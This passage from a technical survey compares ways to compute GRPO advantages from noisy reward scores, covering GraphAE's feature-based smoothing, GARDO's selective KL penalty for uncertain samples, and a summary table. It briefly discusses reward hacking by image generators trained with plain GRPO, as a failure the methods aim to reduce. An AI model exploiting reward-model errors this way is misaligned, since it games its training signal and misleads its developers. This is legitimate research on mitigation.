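The same thing could happen with image rewards if a method added PickScore and HPS-v2.1 scores, whose scales differ greatly, and then subtracted the mean. DanceGRPO prevents this by computing a separate advantage for each reward model. Dividing each reward by its spread across the batch would keep the scales comparable and still give near-tied groups less weight.

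### Smoothing scores across similar outputs

Comparing similar outputs might make individual scores more accurate, which changing the divisor doesn't do. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) is based on the idea that a reward model's internal features contain more information than its final score. If two outputs have nearly the same features but very different scores, at least one of the scores is probably wrong.

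Their method, GraphAE, measures the similarity $K_{ij}$ between each pair of answers in a group, from nearly 0 for very different features to 1 for identical ones. It then looks for new scores $x_i$ that stay close to the old scores $r_i$ but differ little between similar answers. The solution is

$$\tilde r = (I+\lambda L)^{-1} r,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the amount of smoothing. The matrix $L$ has $-K_{ij}$ in each off-diagonal position, and its diagonal entries make every row sum to zero.

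Suppose three outputs have scores of 0.310, 0.300 and 0.302. The first two have identical features, the third is unrelated, and $\lambda = 1$. Smoothing changes the scores to 0.307, 0.303 and 0.302. The gap between the matching outputs shrinks to a third of its original size, and the second output moves from last place to second. This helps if the second output's low score was a mistake, but if the score reflected a real fault that barely shows in the features, smoothing weakens the penalty for that fault.

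Li and colleagues tested GraphAE only on language models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Adding GraphAE to GRPO raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 51.5% to 57.8%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark, from 35.9% to 44.2%. Assigning the features to the wrong answers made the results worse than ordinary GRPO, so the benefit depends on knowing which answers are similar.

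Li and colleagues also tried moving every score toward the group's mean by the same proportion. This should have had almost no effect, because their GRPO formula divides by the group's spread. Yet the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 34.0% at the strongest setting. Either the code didn't divide by the spread, or two nearly identical training runs can differ by about two points by chance. GraphAE's gains are well above two points.

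GraphAE helped mainly in groups with widely spread scores, so it doesn't solve the problem of near-tied groups either. Where the original spread was above 7.5, the group's average reward rose by 10.4, but where it was below 2.5, the average fell by 1.4.

The calculation takes less than a millisecond for a group of eight, and it could use the feature vectors that image reward models such as PickScore already compute. But GraphAE may do little for images that differ only through independent sampler noise, because it sets its similarity scale from the median distance in each group. If all the images are about equally far apart, every pair gets a similar $K_{ij}$, and the method moves every score toward the mean by the same proportion, which normalization cancels. It should work better when a group contains distinct clusters, such as two different layouts. Even then, similar images may share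 an error that averaging doesn't remove, as when a reward model overrates two dark pictures.

### Restraining samples with uncertain scores

*GARDO* leaves uncertain scores as they are and limits how far the model can follow them. Flow-GRPO's KL term applies to every sample, so it also slows learning from reliable scores. GARDO applies the penalty selectively, to samples whose scores are uncertain. In a simplified form, the objective for sample $i$ is

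$$A_i\text{-term} - \beta\,g_i\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

where the gate $g_i$ is 1 for an uncertain sample and 0 for the others. The penalty also adapts as training goes on, and a separate part of the method encourages variety.

Ordinary GRPO without a KL term reached a high training reward but scored poorly on aesthetics, HPSv3 and variety. GARDO reached a comparable training reward about as quickly and kept much better scores on the other three metrics. GARDO without its variety component learned as fast as GRPO without a KL term and still reduced reward hacking, so the selective penalty seems to work on its own.

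The penalty limits how far the model moves on an uncertain sample, but the gate doesn't correct the sample's advantage. If the advantage has the wrong sign, the update still pushes the model in the wrong direction. Like SURE-LRM's variances, the gate may also miss biased scores that don't look uncertain.

### Which errors each change reduces

These methods address different parts of the problem:

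| Change | What it reduces | What it leaves | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rates from existing scores | Influence of one extreme score | Wrong order, full weight of near-tied groups, most bias | Image generator |
| Pairwise judge | Errors that the new judge makes less often | Full weight of near-tied groups, the judge's own bias | Image generator |
| Super-linear shaping with batch spread | Influence of small differences and near-tied groups | Wrong order, bias; gives extreme errors more influence | Image generators |
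| No group spread | Excess weight of near-tied groups | Wrong order, bias | Image generators and language models |
| GraphAE | Errors that similar outputs don't share | Shared errors, including bias | Language models |
| GARDO's selective penalty | Drift caused by uncertain scores | Wrong signs, confident bias | Image generators |

Of the changes in the table, GraphAE and the pairwise judge can systematically correct a wrong order because they use extra information to rank the outputs again. G²RPO, which scores extra finishes of each image, can correct the order too. GARDO uses extra information to tell which scores are uncertain, but this only sets the penalty and doesn't change the order. The remaining changes only affect how strongly the model follows the order it gets.

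Some of these changes could be combined. Pref-GRPO could divide its win rates by the batch's spread instead of the group's. A group the judge ranked at random would then count a little more than half as much as one it ranked consistently. This would need no extra images or comparisons, but it appears to be untested in published work.
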